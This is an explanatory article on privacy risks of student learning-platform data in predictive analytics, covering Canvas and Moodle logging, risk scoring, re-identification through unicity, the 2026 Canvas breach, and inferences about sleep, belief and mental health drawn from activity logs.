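# Privacy and sensitivity of student learning-platform data used in predictive analytics

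## What learning platforms record and how universities predict from it

A learning management system (LMS) is software that a university uses to deliver course materials, assignments, grades, discussions and messages. Two of the best known are Canvas, made by the US company Instructure, and the open-source Moodle. An LMS records what students and staff do in it, and many universities use those records for predictive analytics, which uses statistical or machine-learning models to estimate a student's future outcome, such as failing a course or leaving university. Courses need much of this data to run, such as the essays that lecturers mark. Prediction is an additional use, and it raises most of the privacy questions.

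Few students can avoid leaving such records. The *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) found that 92 percent of the US campus technology chiefs who answered regard the LMS as the hub of digital learning at their institution. One product can also serve a large part of a country's universities. The 2026 hack of Canvas affected about 160 UK universities, though it caused limited damage (Scroxton, 2026).

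### What the system stores

The activity log is the platform's time-stamped list of events, such as page views, submissions and logins, each tied to an account. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's glossary entry *Page Views (Canvas)* defines a page view as any loading or reloading of a page in a Canvas course, so a student who refreshes a page three times adds three entries to the log.

Besides the log, learning platforms store submitted work, grades, forum posts, requests to assess a classmate's work, and private messages. They also keep a profile of each user. *Users*, a page of Instructure's developer documentation, lists fields for name, email address, time zone and last login, and optional fields for pronouns and a short biography.

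Private messages have the least predictable content, because students write whatever they want a teacher to know. In September 2026 Instructure confirmed to the University of Melbourne that the breach involved Canvas messages sent between 2019 and May 2026. In *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026), the university reminds students not to send confidential personal or health information through the LMS, and directs them to a separate portal to request an extension or special consideration. Presumably some had explained their illnesses in messages. The university also contacted a small number of students whose messages contained information that may increase their risk of identity theft.

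According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison glossary, Canvas page views do not cover what students do in connected tools, such as a publisher's homework site or a video service that a lecturer links to from the course page, so a university that wants that activity has to get it from the tool itself. The gap may be growing. In Flaherty and Custer's survey, 47 percent of the technology chiefs said that students and faculty increasingly use tools outside the LMS.

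### One entry in the log

Instructure publishes a sample of the record that Canvas makes of a single page view. The fields are real, but the values are illustrative, since the entry lists both an iPhone or iPad app and a browser on a Mac. The table describes the main fields in plain words.

| Field | What it holds in the sample entry |
|---|---|
| Account | The user's number, 1234 |
| Time | 1 October 2013, 19:49:47 UTC |
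| Page | The address of the page requested, here the user's conversations |
| Action | What the server did in response, here listing discussions |
| Course and item | The course, and the assignment or discussion within it, if any |
| Time on page | About 7.21 seconds |
| Participation | Whether the request counted as taking part, such as handing in homework; here it did not |
| Trigger | Whether the user made the request or the page sent it automatically |
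| Device | The browser and operating system |
| Network address | The IP address from which the request came |
| Session | A code shared by all requests in the same session |
| Real user | The account of anyone who was acting as this user at the time |

"Time on page" is an approximation. Canvas counts the seconds in which a user interacts with the page, for example by clicking or typing, so it can undercount time spent reading. Instructure says the recorded time has a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 5 minutes. The last row exists because an administrator can use Canvas as another user. This is one of several ways the person at the keyboard can differ from the account named in an entry.

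Moodle's *Logging 2*, a design page from about 2014, describes how Moodle creates a similar record. When a student submits an assignment, the assignment module triggers an event. A component called the log manager checks the administrator's settings to decide whether to keep the event. If so, it passes the event to one or more log stores, which may apply their own filters before writing the entry, optionally with the network address. Sites can therefore choose to keep less, but the developers' principle was "Log everything we possibly can think of" because, they reasoned, nobody could foresee every analysis that people might later want. They wrote that the change was "not about profiling", but their ideas for using the new event data included identifying at-risk students based on their involvement in a course.

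### From the log to a risk score

That idea is now built into ordinary software. Moodle includes an analytics engine that uses machine learning, often on the stored logs, to predict student outcomes and warn of them. The process follows roughly the same order in every product.

The university first collects the LMS records, then may use them alone or with other data to make predictions. *Selling Student Success*, an analysis of how vendors market these prediction tools, describes predictions of student success that combine demographic, behavioural and academic data.

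Raw log entries are of little use to a model, so analysts use them to compute features, which are quantities such as the number of days since a student last logged in. Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces*, did this for three theoretical computer science courses at two German universities, with 137, 104 and 148 students. They turned each week's traces into indicators meant to reflect how students managed their time, regulated their effort and stayed engaged. The researchers inferred effort from activity in the system, since it was not recorded directly.

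Next comes training, which needs students whose results the university already knows. The known result is the outcome label, for example a grade below a set mark. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the model gives a student the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ.

The x's are the student's features and the b's are weights. Training means finding the weights that best fit what happened to past students. As an invented example, suppose the only feature is days since last login, b₀ is −2 and b₁ is 0.2. A student who logged in today has an estimated risk of about 12 percent, and one who has been away for ten days has 50 percent. Schwerter and colleagues used a more elaborate regression called Elastic Net, which shrinks or drops the weights of weak features. They compared it with two methods that combine many decision trees.

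The university then computes the same features for current students and runs them through the trained model. Each student gets a risk score, which is the estimated chance of a bad outcome. This step assumes that current students and their courses resemble those in the training data.

An early alert is a notice sent to staff or to the student when a risk score or a single indicator passes a threshold. *Beyond Compliance* (Varadaraju and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes a hypothetical but typical case in large first-year courses. Every week the system checks whether a student has stayed out of the LMS for a week, has failed to hand in two assignments, has attended less than 75 percent of classes, or is averaging under 70 percent in the course. It uses these four indicators to give each student a score between 0 and 100. Students who score 60 or above appear on an adviser's dashboard, and the adviser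 should write to them within 48 hours.

Staff can set the indicators and weights in a scheme of this kind by hand, without a trained model. If each of the four indicators were worth 25 points, a student would need three of them to reach a threshold of 60 but only two to reach 40. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar point out that lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 could drastically increase the number of flagged students, and argue that nobody should make such a change informally.

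### What universities hope to gain

The stated aim of these predictions is to help students earlier. Schwerter and colleagues note that in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, only about 68 percent of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics complete their degrees. By the time an exam shows that a student is in trouble, the course is usually over. A warning in the first weeks would leave time for feedback, extra teaching or a conversation. Some systems address the student directly. Purdue University's Signals, described in Slade's *Applications of Student Data in Higher Education* (2016), showed students their own progress and linked them to support where they needed it.

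The other aim is retention, or keeping students enrolled until they graduate. The two aims partly overlap. Slade cites a study of Australian universities in which one group of senior leaders saw analytics mainly as a technical way to improve retention, while another hoped to use it to improve the quality of learning.

Retaining students also raises revenue. Georgia State University now graduates 3,500 more students a year than it did a decade ago, which brings in a gross $80 million a year in additional revenue, according to the *Sustaining Change Insights Report* (2025). That sum does not measure the effect of prediction alone, because the kind of reform the university promotes to other colleges also covers registration, advising and financial aid, but it does explain the commercial interest in prediction. *Selling Student Success* examined vendors' marketing material and found that it often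 invoked equity but emphasized financial value for the institution.

The best recent figures on how common these systems are come from Flaherty and Custer's survey of US technology chiefs in March and April 2026. Of those who answered, 72 percent said their institution uses early alert and intervention systems. Fifty-five percent of institutions used predictive analytics to forecast enrolment and retention, 54 percent to identify at-risk students early, and 15 percent to support mental health and wellness. Seventeen percent did not use it for student success at all. These percentages are rough because only 130 of the 2,379 people invited took part, and officers with more analytics to report may have been more likely to respond.

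Older estimates vary even more. *Selling Student Success* cites a 2018 survey in which 89 percent of respondents used predictive analytics, while Schwerter and colleagues repeat a 2019 estimate that about a third of US institutions, or roughly 1,400, had predictive or early-warning systems. Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey counted and whom it asked, but the practice is clearly widespread in the United States.

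### Why the data can be sensitive

A single page view is usually harmless, but a degree produces a very large number of entries, and enough of them can single out a student even without a name. Teachers, classmates, apps and other people and programs also write to the record, so an entry is not always good evidence of what the student did. Prediction then gives entries a meaning they did not have when the system stored them. For example, a rule may count a week without a login as a sign of failure, but Varadaraju and Vijayakumar observe that the student may have been studying offline, commuting long hours or sharing a computer.

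Student data can be sensitive in a legal or a practical sense. European and UK law give stricter protection to special category data, such as data about health, religion or ethnicity. A message telling a tutor about a diagnosis contains such data. The time at which a student opened a reading list does not appear to fall into this category, but it may still be sensitive in practice, depending on what someone can do with it.

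*Open Data, Grey Data, and Stewardship* (Borgman, 2018) uses the term "grey data" for the data that universities accumulate about people through daily teaching, learning and administration. Borgman writes that when a university joins time-stamped LMS records to its other student data, it creates an extensive profile that can serve learning analytics, reports to accreditors, academic research or surveillance. Much grey data nevertheless falls outside US privacy rules. Predictions can also cover applicants who have never logged in. Slade's list of applications for a university intent on retention includes predicting how likely applicants are to finish their studies before they begin, in order to tighten admissions.

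## How a large volume of small events identifies a student

Universities that share activity logs with researchers commonly pseudonymise them first, replacing each student's name, email address and student number with a code. All of a student's entries keep the same code so that analysts can follow that student's work through a term. Anyone who can link a few entries to a real student can therefore find all of that student's other entries in the logs.

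Re-identification means identifying the person behind an unnamed record, usually by matching the record with outside information. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026) describes how this could happen to a student who mentions studying in several social media posts. A researcher who holds the log looks for student codes that were active at the times of the posts. If only one code fits, the researcher can read everything else filed under that student's code, perhaps including final marks in every module. A data-sharing agreement may forbid this matching, but nobody can detect it.

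Social media is only one source of such knowledge. Classmates can usually see who posted in a course forum and when. Lecturers have dated emails from their students, and a flatmate may remember a student being up at two in the morning to finish an essay.

### Why a few moments are enough

A four-month term contains about 175,000 minutes, and a student uses the learning platform in only a small share of them. Many other students may have been online during any one of those minutes, but few will also have been online during two more of them.

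A simple calculation shows how fast the candidates disappear. Suppose that a share q of students is active at any given minute, and that students choose their times independently. Among N students, the expected number of other people who were active at all k of the moments known to an outsider is

(N − 1) × qᵏ.

If q is 5 percent in a group of 752 students, one known moment leaves about 38 other candidates, two leave about 2, and three leave about 0.1, so in most cases nobody else fits. A larger group protects a student only until a few more moments are known. With 300,000 users, four known moments leave about 2 other candidates, and five leave about 0.1.

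Real students do not choose independently when to use the platform. A whole class may open the same slides at the start of a lecture, so knowing that a student did this rules out almost nobody in the class. Researchers have to test real logs to find out how easily students can be identified.

### Unicity

Unicity is the share of people in a dataset who can be singled out from a given number of their events. Ito and colleagues credit the measure to de Montjoye and colleagues' 2013 study of people's movements. Other researchers have since applied it to credit card transactions, web browsing histories and the apps installed on phones. It suits activity logs because it works on collections of events, whereas the tools that education researchers more often use to assess re-identification risk take a table of students' characteristics as input.

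The calculation has six steps:

1. Keep only the fields that an outsider might know, such as the time of each event.
2. Choose a number of students, m, at random, or take everyone.
3. For each chosen student, draw a few of that student's own events at random. These stand for what the outsider knows.
4. Count how many students in the whole dataset have all of the drawn events in their record.
5. If the count is one, mark the student as unique.
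6. Divide the number of unique students by m.

The result ranges from 0, where nobody is unique, to 1, where everybody is. It depends on which events the computer happens to draw, so researchers repeat the calculation and average the results.

Here is an invented class of five students. A cross means that the student was active in that minute.

| Student | Mon 10:02 | Mon 21:40 | Tue 09:30 | Wed 14:05 | Thu 08:15 |
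|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × | × | | × | |
| 2 | × | | × | × | |
| 3 | × | × | | | × |
| 4 | × | | × | | × |
| 5 | × | | | × | × |

If the outsider knows one event, unicity is 0, since at least two students were active in every one of these minutes.

Suppose the outsider now knows two events for each student. The computer draws Monday 21:40 and Wednesday 14:05 for Student 1. Nobody else was active at both times, so Student 1 is unique. Student 2's draw, Monday 10:02 and Tuesday 09:30, also fits Student 4. Student 3's draw, Monday 10:02 and Thursday 08:15, fits three students. Student 4's draw, Tuesday 09:30 and Thursday 08:15, fits nobody else, so Student 4 is also unique. Student 5's draw, Monday 10:02 and Wednesday 14:05, fits three students. Two of the five students are unique, so the unicity for this round is 0.4. Exactly one of each student's three possible pairs of events is unique,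 so the average over many rounds approaches one third.

An outsider who knows three of a student's events can always identify that student, so unicity is 1. None of the five students did anything unusual, and no single entry in the table would embarrass or identify anyone. Knowing that a student was online on Monday at 10:02 does not help the outsider, because everybody was online then.

### Results from four real datasets

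Ito and colleagues ran this calculation on four sets of learning records. Two came from BookRoll, an e-book system that logs when a reader opens a document, turns a page, highlights a passage or writes a note. One of these covered a single university module and the other a Japanese secondary school. The third set came from the language app Duolingo, and the fourth, called EdNet, from an app people use to prepare for an English test. Only the university set comes from higher education, but all four consist of time-stamped events like those in an LMS log.

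| Dataset | People | Records | Period | Records per person (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookRoll, university module | 51 | 66,259 | 4 months | about 1,300 |
| BookRoll, secondary school | 752 | 6,486,986 | 4 months | about 8,600 |
| Duolingo | 115,222 | 12,854,226 | 2 weeks | about 110 |
| EdNet | 297,915 | 131,441,538 | 15 months | about 440 |

The researchers gave their hypothetical attacker only the times of events, rounded to the minute because an outsider would be unlikely to know the exact second when somebody turned a page. They tested everyone in the two BookRoll datasets and samples of 2,500 people from the two apps, averaging ten runs in each case.

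In the school data, unicity was 0.913 for four one-minute time points, meaning that an attacker who knew four minutes in which a pupil had used BookRoll could pick out that pupil's record in about 91 percent of cases. Unicity was lower in the university module when the attacker knew only a few time points, probably because its students attended the same lectures at the same times. It became high there too as the number of known time points grew.

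The two apps gave lower values, which levelled off below 0.6 for Duolingo and below 0.3 for EdNet. Ito and colleagues think this is probably because the apps had many more users, but that may be only part of the reason. In the simple calculation above, an attacker only needs to learn another moment or two to pick someone out of a larger group, so group size alone would not make the values level off. Perhaps many people try an app briefly and leave too few active minutes to set them apart, however much the attacker knows.

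Some people can also be easy to identify even when the average risk is low. One percent of EdNet's users would be almost 3,000 people, and a person who studies at odd hours is more exposed than average. For this reason Ito and colleagues would want stronger protection than pseudonymisation before anyone shared even the app data.

### Replacing times with dates

One remedy is to make the times less precise. Ito and colleagues tried replacing each minute with a longer window, up to a whole day. Recording only the date brought unicity close to zero in the school, Duolingo and EdNet data, even when the attacker knew eight dates on which a person had been active.

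In the university module, replacing times with dates failed to protect several students, even against an attacker who knew only a few of the dates. This is probably because students did not open the reading every day, so the days on which they did were distinctive. In the invented class, dates also protect only some students. They hide Student 1 among Students 2 and 5, who were also active on Monday and Wednesday, but Student 2 is still the only one who worked on both Tuesday and Wednesday. Average unicity for two known events falls from one third to one fifth.

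The failure matters because universities commonly study modules of about 50 students. Coarser times also help an attacker in one respect, because it is easier to learn that somebody studied on Tuesday than that they studied at 09:30.

Coarsening timestamps to dates removes more useful information for some analyses than for others. A university could still compute a feature such as days since last login, which needs only dates, but it could not study whether students work late at night.

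### From a unique record to a named person

Even when only one code fits four moments, an attacker needs reliable outside knowledge of those moments to identify the student. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that unicity may overstate the risk for this reason. Their calculation assumes that the attacker already knows the student is in the dataset and makes no mistakes about the times. A real attacker might see a post at 21:45 about reading that ended at 21:40, and the exact match would fail. The moments that outsiders know are also not a random selection, since many of them will fall in lectures, when everybody is online.

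In other respects, the test understates what an attacker could do. It used only times, whereas a Canvas page view also includes the page, the device and the network address. Each extra detail an attacker knows can only shorten the list of candidates. The two BookRoll sets also cover one term, and Ito and colleagues expect a longer record to make each person more distinctive. A university that keeps logs for a whole degree has several years of timestamps for every student.

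The probability that someone will identify a given student depends on who has the log and how much they know about the people in it, so 0.913 is not that probability. Learning logs often stay within a university, and someone there could know a good deal more about the students than a stranger on another continent, who may know nothing useful.

### How students react to the risk

Ito and colleagues then surveyed 19 undergraduates about what they would do if they learned of this risk. The students attended a Japanese public university and used BookRoll in their own courses. The scenario was hypothetical, but the risk figures came from the real BookRoll data.

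The researchers first asked whether the students would share their raw data, with names, for research. Most said yes, but five of those who explained how sharing would affect them said they would behave differently. One would keep the reading open to look studious, and another would take fewer notes to avoid revealing gaps in their knowledge. The researchers then explained pseudonymisation and asked again, and this time no one expected to change how they used the system.

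Finally, the students heard how easily someone who knew a few of the times a student had used the system could pick out that student's pseudonymised record. None of the 19 had known this. Five became less willing to share their data, and four who would still share it said they would change what they posted on social media. One would stop posting anything that showed when they were using the system.

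A sample of nineteen students at one university is too small and narrow to show how common such reactions are, and people do not always do what they say they would. The finding that none of the students knew about the risk is more solid. They were comfortable with pseudonymised data because they overestimated how well the codes protected them.

### How few people can change a finding

If students withdraw their data, the analysis of what remains may come out differently. To see how much this could matter, Ito and colleagues chose a typical research topic, the times of day at which people study. They divided the day into four periods and measured how evenly each person spread their study time over them, using entropy:

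H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄),

where the p's are the shares of time in each period, and a period without any study adds nothing. Someone who always studies in the same period scores 0, and someone who divides the time equally among all four scores 2. A low score therefore indicates a strong habit.

The researchers then used linear regression to predict this score from other features of the log. A single analysis might have been unusually fragile or sturdy, so they had three language models write many. Each model saw a description of the data, but not the data itself, and wrote code to compute features and choose among them. The researchers then used a statistical method that estimates the smallest group of people whose removal would reverse a result. A result could reverse by changing direction, for example from "more" to "less", or by gaining or losing statistical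 significance, the usual test of whether a pattern could be chance.

In all four datasets, removing fewer than 10 percent of the people was enough to overturn a substantial share of the results in one of these ways. In the university module, that is at most five students. The estimates are rougher for the two BookRoll sets because the method becomes unstable with few people.

These are worst cases, because the method looks for the people whose absence would most undermine the finding. The students who actually withdrew would be a different group, and the finding might hold without them. But they would not be a random group either. Students who study at unusual hours are easier to identify, so they might have more reason to withdraw, and their withdrawal would directly affect a study of when people work.

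Ito and colleagues call this the third-party access effect, in which outsiders learn something different from the data because they have access to it. They show that it could happen but leave it to later experiments to test whether it does. They also say that a prediction model trained without the students who opted out might serve those students worse. Stronger protections such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result, might reduce the risk and the incentive to opt out.

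### The 2026 Canvas breach

Re-identification matters when a log has no names. Most LMS records do have names, because teachers need to know whose work they are marking. A large volume of these records poses a simpler danger, which is that one intrusion can expose many years of data from many universities. The clearest example is the spring 2026 attack on Canvas, which exposed stored data and did not result from prediction.

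The University of Michigan's *Nationwide Canvas Security Incident FAQ* (2026) reports that Instructure detected an intruder on 29 April and revoked the intruder's access. On 7 May the company discovered further activity from the same incident, which had changed pages that some users saw while logged in. Michigan restricted access to Canvas on all three of its campuses and restored it the next day. Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) traces the problem to a weakness in the support tickets of the company's free service for teachers.

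Instructure's first public description of the stolen data listed names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages among users, according to the University of Memphis, which quoted the company's wording as of 5 May. Instructure had found no evidence that the attackers took passwords, dates of birth, government identifiers or financial information. It later added course names and enrolment information, and said that "core learning data" (course content, submissions and credentials) was safe.

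In a fact sheet, Instructure (2026) also stated that none of the affected fields were "intended to include" healthcare information, student grades or disciplinary records. Even if that is accurate, students may write about these subjects in messages, so the most sensitive material in an LMS may be in a field that the supplier does not class as sensitive.

On 6 May Instructure told the University of Melbourne that the stolen data appeared to include information like usernames, student email addresses and course names. Only in September did it supply the data showing that the theft covered seven years of messages, back to 2019. The university asks anyone with urgent safety concerns, for instance because of domestic violence or a court order, to contact its support service, which suggests it feared the messages might contain information that could put people in danger.

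Portland State University's *Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) helps to explain the delay. In July Instructure told the university that the attackers had accessed messages between its users, but not its account data. The company was still analysing the messages and hoped to deliver them in late September. A supplier can quickly list names and email addresses because they are in labelled columns, but someone has to search the text of the messages to find out who mentioned an illness.

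### How many people and institutions

The largest figures came from the attackers. CNN's *Canvas hack* (2026) reported that the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed in a ransom note of 3 May to have breached the data of 275 million people and to have access to several billion private messages. The figure of about 8,800 institutions also came from the group. Security Boulevard's *Instructure Hacker Claims Data Theft From 8,800 Schools and Universities* (2026) reported that the group published a list of 8,809 colleges, school districts and online education platforms, and claimed 280 million records.

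ShinyHunters' figures were inconsistent. Security Boulevard's *ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility for Breach of EdTech Company Instructure* (2026) repeats another outlet's report that the group had claimed more than 240 million records from almost 15,000 institutions. Instructure had not publicly confirmed the scale of the theft when TechRepublic published *Canvas Breach May Put 275M Users, 9,000 Schools at Risk*.

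The list of institutions may be genuine and still not be a list of victims. Trend Micro's *What Is the Instructure Canvas Breach* describes it as "almost certainly" a dump of Canvas customer accounts, and the University of Michigan says approximately 9,000 institutions use Canvas. However, the University of Canberra's *Australia-wide Canvas learning management platform breach* (2026) cites Instructure as the source for its statement that the breach affected 9,000 institutions worldwide.

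Later checks cleared some of the institutions on the attackers' list. *Resolution Canvas Outage May 2026* (University of Puget Sound, 2026) reports that the university had counted itself among more than 8,000 affected institutions in May, but that by 17 June Instructure had told it the incident did not involve its data. *Canvas Update, May 27, 2026* (Del Casino and Wessells, 2026) gave San José State University similar news. At the University of Michigan, Instructure reported that the Dearborn campus was unaffected, while the other two campuses were still waiting to hear. Fewer institutions therefore probably lost data than the attackers listed.

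### How much harm it did

The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which rates the severity of cyber incidents, reviewed the attack in June. *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that the attack fell below the centre's lowest category, which starts at a loss of £10 million or an impact on more than 0.01 percent of UK organisations. Most of the cost came from responding to the attack, since the interruption to teaching was short. The centre found no evidence that the attackers had moved from Canvas into the universities' other systems. *Canvas cyber incident prompts HE resilience warning* (CIR Magazine, 2026) reports that the roughly 160 UK institutions were about 70 universities, 50 colleges and 40 specialist schools, and that the attackers accessed messages in only a limited number of cases.

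This is good evidence that the financial damage in the UK was limited, but weaker evidence about privacy. The centre's scale is based on money and organisations, so it barely accounts for a student whose tutor knew about a violent partner and whose message about it has now been obtained by a stranger. The review also appeared about three months before Melbourne received the data on its messages.

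Nobody outside can be sure where the data is now. On 11 May Instructure announced that, under an agreement, the attackers had returned the data, supplied digital records of its destruction and promised not to extort any customers. It did not say whether it had paid. According to the University of Michigan, Instructure conceded that there is never complete certainty with cyber criminals. The Cyber Monitoring Centre considers promises to delete data after a ransom payment unreliable, even with apparent technical proof. In October the University of Melbourne still understood that the data was not public.

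The centre considers direct extortion of students unlikely and convincing fraudulent emails more likely. Old course data helps make such emails convincing. An email that names a student's lecturer and mentions an extension the student requested is much harder to recognise as fraud than a generic one.

### The risk of keeping records for years

A student who sent a message in 2019 and graduated in 2020 could still have been a victim in 2026, long after the message was needed for a course. If messages had been deleted a year after each course ended, the attackers could not have reached most of the seven years of messages. Universities have reasons to keep only a small part of what an LMS stores for longer than that. They need grades to support transcripts for decades, and an appeal may depend on who told whom about a deadline.

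Predictive analytics gives universities another reason to keep old logs, because several years of them make a larger training set. Logs saved for prediction can be stolen, as the Canvas messages were. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone kept those messages for prediction, and Instructure's list of what the attackers took does not include page views.

Stolen messages could also make a pseudonymised log easier to re-identify. Sending a message is activity on the platform, so if each message comes with its sender's name and the time of sending, as seems likely, it gives an attacker a time when a named person was active. Someone who held four messages from one student and a log without names could look for the one code that was active at all four times. No one is known to have done this with the Canvas data, but a university that releases a pseudonymised log cannot know which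 other records about its students are already in circulation or will leak later.

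## What activity logs can reveal about health, belief and circumstances

Someone who knows whose log they are reading can also infer things the student never entered in it. A person or a model can combine entries that are harmless on their own to work out a new fact, such as when the student usually sleeps.

Students state some of the most sensitive facts in an LMS outright, for example by asking for an extension because of a miscarriage. The messages that attackers took from Canvas may well include requests like this. Students also leave behind login times, account settings and network addresses without meaning to disclose anything, and whoever reads these has to guess what they mean.

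### Daily rhythms from login times

In *3.4 million real-world learning management system logins reveal the majority of students*, Smarr and Schirmer (2018) used login times to estimate the daily rhythms of 14,894 students at Northeastern Illinois University in Chicago. The logins covered four semesters, from autumn 2014 to spring 2016. The university linked the logins to each student's age, gender, timetable and grades, and replaced student numbers with codes before giving the file to the researchers.

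The researchers found each student's median login time on days with a class and on days without one. They treated the clock as a circle, so that logins at 23:59 and 00:01 average to midnight rather than noon. They assumed that days without classes are closer to a student's natural rhythm, and used the gap between the two medians to estimate social jet lag, the mismatch between a person's body clock and the hours that school or work imposes. A student with a median login of 17:00 on free days and 15:30 on class days would have a social jet lag of an hour and a half.

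By this measure, 49.2 percent of students shifted at least half an hour earlier on class days, 10.4 percent shifted at least half an hour later, and the rest stayed within half an hour. Larger shifts went with lower grades. The researchers sorted the students who shifted earlier into bands by the size of their shift, which accounted for 87 percent of the variation in the bands' average grades. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so this figure is a poor guide to how well anyone could predict one student's grades from their logins.

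Smarr and Schirmer also classified students as larks, finches or owls by their median login time on free days. The typical median was 12:46 for larks and 20:20 for owls, and owls had lower grades whatever time their classes began. The researchers describe being early or late as largely genetic. If the labels are right, login times were enough to sort students by a partly inherited trait.

The researchers never measured anyone's sleep, so they could not confirm the labels. Instead, they checked that logins varied with gender, age and season. Men were more active than women after midnight, for example, and older students started earlier in the day, as sleep research would predict. This is reasonable evidence about groups, but a particular "owl" may just have a job that ends at seven. The 3.4 million logins also average only about 93 per student per semester, or less than one a day, which the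 researchers acknowledge is too few to follow an individual's rhythm every day.

Yeo, Lai and colleagues (2023) compared LMS logins with sleep in *Early morning university classes are associated with impaired sleep and academic performance*. They pooled 17.4 million logins from 39,458 students at the National University of Singapore and sorted them by the time of each student's first class that day. They looked for the stretch of the night in which logins stayed below half their average rate. Separately, 181 students wore wrist sensors for six weeks to track their sleep.

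The time when logins picked up in the morning predicted students' average wake time, with a typical error of 7 minutes. Logins did not predict the time students fell asleep, which hardly varied with the timetable. Sensors showed that students slept about 1.2 hours less before an 8:00 class than before a day without classes, and the quiet period in the logins was about 0.9 hours shorter.

The Singapore study shows that a university can estimate the average waking time of a large group from LMS logins. The study compared eight pairs of averages, one for each of seven class start times and one for days without classes, and did not match any student's logins with that student's own sleep. Yeo and colleagues say that their method cannot track daily changes in one student's sleep. They also excluded anyone who did paid work between 23:00 and 7:00 from the sensor study. A lack of logins at night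 is most likely to be misleading for these students, since they may be working rather than sleeping.

### Plausible inferences from times, settings and networks

A long series of timestamps or the settings on a student's account might support more personal guesses. The guesses in this table are plausible but undemonstrated, and neither of the sleep studies tested them.

| Pattern in the records | What someone might infer | Another explanation |
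|---|---|---|
| No activity from Friday evening to Saturday evening, every week | The student keeps the Jewish Sabbath | A weekend job, or regular visits home |
| Logins only after 22:00 on weekdays | The student works or cares for a child | A preference for studying late |
| Two silent weeks in mid-term, then a burst of work | The student was ill | A bereavement, a holiday or offline study |
| 75 minutes for every 60-minute quiz | The student has a disability | A temporary injury |
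| A network address in another country | The student has gone abroad | Software that routes the connection through that country |

These guesses are much more reliable when the records cover a longer period. One Saturday without a login means nothing. The Sabbath begins around sunset on Friday, so an observant student in London would stop before four in December and at nearly nine in late May. The hours of a weekend job would not change with the sunset, so an analyst with a full year of records from a student who logs in often could probably tell the two apart.

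Universities usually grant extra quiz time for a documented reason. This setting alone therefore gives a teaching assistant who can see it good reason to suspect that a student has a disability or health condition, though it doesn't show which one.

Location is easier to demonstrate, at least with a second set of records. The network address in an LMS log can often show whether a student was on campus or at home, but it seldom identifies the room, as Wi-Fi logs can. Yeo and colleagues had access to connections from more than 6,500 campus access points, which the university kept in the same research store as its LMS data. They matched the connections with timetables to estimate how often each of 23,391 students attended large lectures. In 53 class sessions, the Wi-Fi totals closely tracked the lecturers' own counts, with a correlation of 0.98. Matching totals can still hide errors about individuals,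 such as a student who left their phone at home. The researchers did not look at sensitive locations, but with only a different list of rooms, the same method could place a phone near a prayer room or a counselling service.

### Depression, anxiety and stress

Some researchers have looked for signs of poor mental health in the logs. VarastehNezhad and Taghiyareh (2026), in *Behavioral and Performance Indicators of Depression and Anxiety in Electronic Learning Systems*, studied two computer engineering courses at a large public university in Iran. Of 104 students, 97 completed two standard questionnaires, one on depression and one on anxiety, in return for half a point out of 20. The questionnaires ran inside Moodle, so the learning platform also collected answers about the students' mood, sleep and appetite.

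The researchers turned each student's log into features such as the number of events between midnight and 6:00, the share of activity at weekends, and how long before a deadline the student handed in work. Within each course, they then compared students who reported moderate or severe symptoms with the other students.

In the smaller course, with 37 students, those with depressive symptoms averaged 60 events at night, compared with 26 for the others. In the larger course, with 60 students, those with depressive symptoms were, by contrast, less active at night than the others. They did 42 percent of their work in the afternoon, compared with 32 percent for the other students. They also submitted one practical assignment about 13 hours before the deadline on average, while the others submitted it more than three days before.

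VarastehNezhad and Taghiyareh take the reversal as evidence that signs of distress differ between courses. Their larger course consisted mostly of fourth-year students and their smaller one mostly of third-years, and the two had different workloads and assessments. They may be right, but chance is also a serious possible explanation in groups this small. The researchers report that 25 comparisons all survived a standard correction for running many tests. However, all 25 were already significant before the correction, and this correction cannot remove any result from a list of only significant ones. The paper describes at least six other comparisons that were not significant.

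The length of a student's longest session is also hard to interpret, because the study counted activity as a single session until the student had been away for more than eight hours. In the smaller course, the longest session of students with depressive symptoms averaged 67,099 units, apparently seconds, which would be almost 19 hours. These students did not necessarily study for that long. A student who logs in at midnight and again at 7:00 is still in the same session, so a long session may partly reflect a short night's sleep.

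The study reports correlations, mostly between about 0.25 and 0.5 in size, but no predictive accuracy, because it did not test a model on new students. One of the largest gaps between depressed students and others was in night activity in the smaller course, at about 1.07 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, if both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a university that set a cutoff halfway between their averages would flag about 70 percent of the depressed students and about 30 percent of the others.

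Now take an invented university with 1,000 students, of whom 200 are depressed:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed (200) | 140 | 60 |
| Not depressed (800) | 240 | 560 |

Only 140 of the 380 flagged students, or 37 percent, are depressed. The rule is right about 70 percent of the 1,000 students, but a rule that called nobody depressed would be right about 80 percent and help no one. An accuracy figure therefore means little without this baseline. In the larger Iranian course, the same rule would have flagged the wrong students.

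Research on student stress reports much higher accuracies, but it uses different data. *Protecting Student Mental Health with a Context-Aware Machine Learning Framework* (Ovi, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports 93 percent accuracy on one dataset and 99.5 percent on another, both made up of survey answers about psychological, academic, environmental and social factors. Predicting stress from what students say about their own lives is much easier than predicting it from clicks, so these results don't show what an LMS can reveal.

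In *Detecting Burnout Among Undergraduate Computing Students with Supervised Machine Learning*, Yeskuatov, Foo and Chua (2025) trained five kinds of model to detect exhaustion, cynicism and a low sense of professional efficacy from university records alone, without surveys. One of their reasons was that survey answers can be biased and surveys take effort to run. But students can choose not to answer a survey, and a model that uses existing records removes that choice unless the university asks for consent in some other way.

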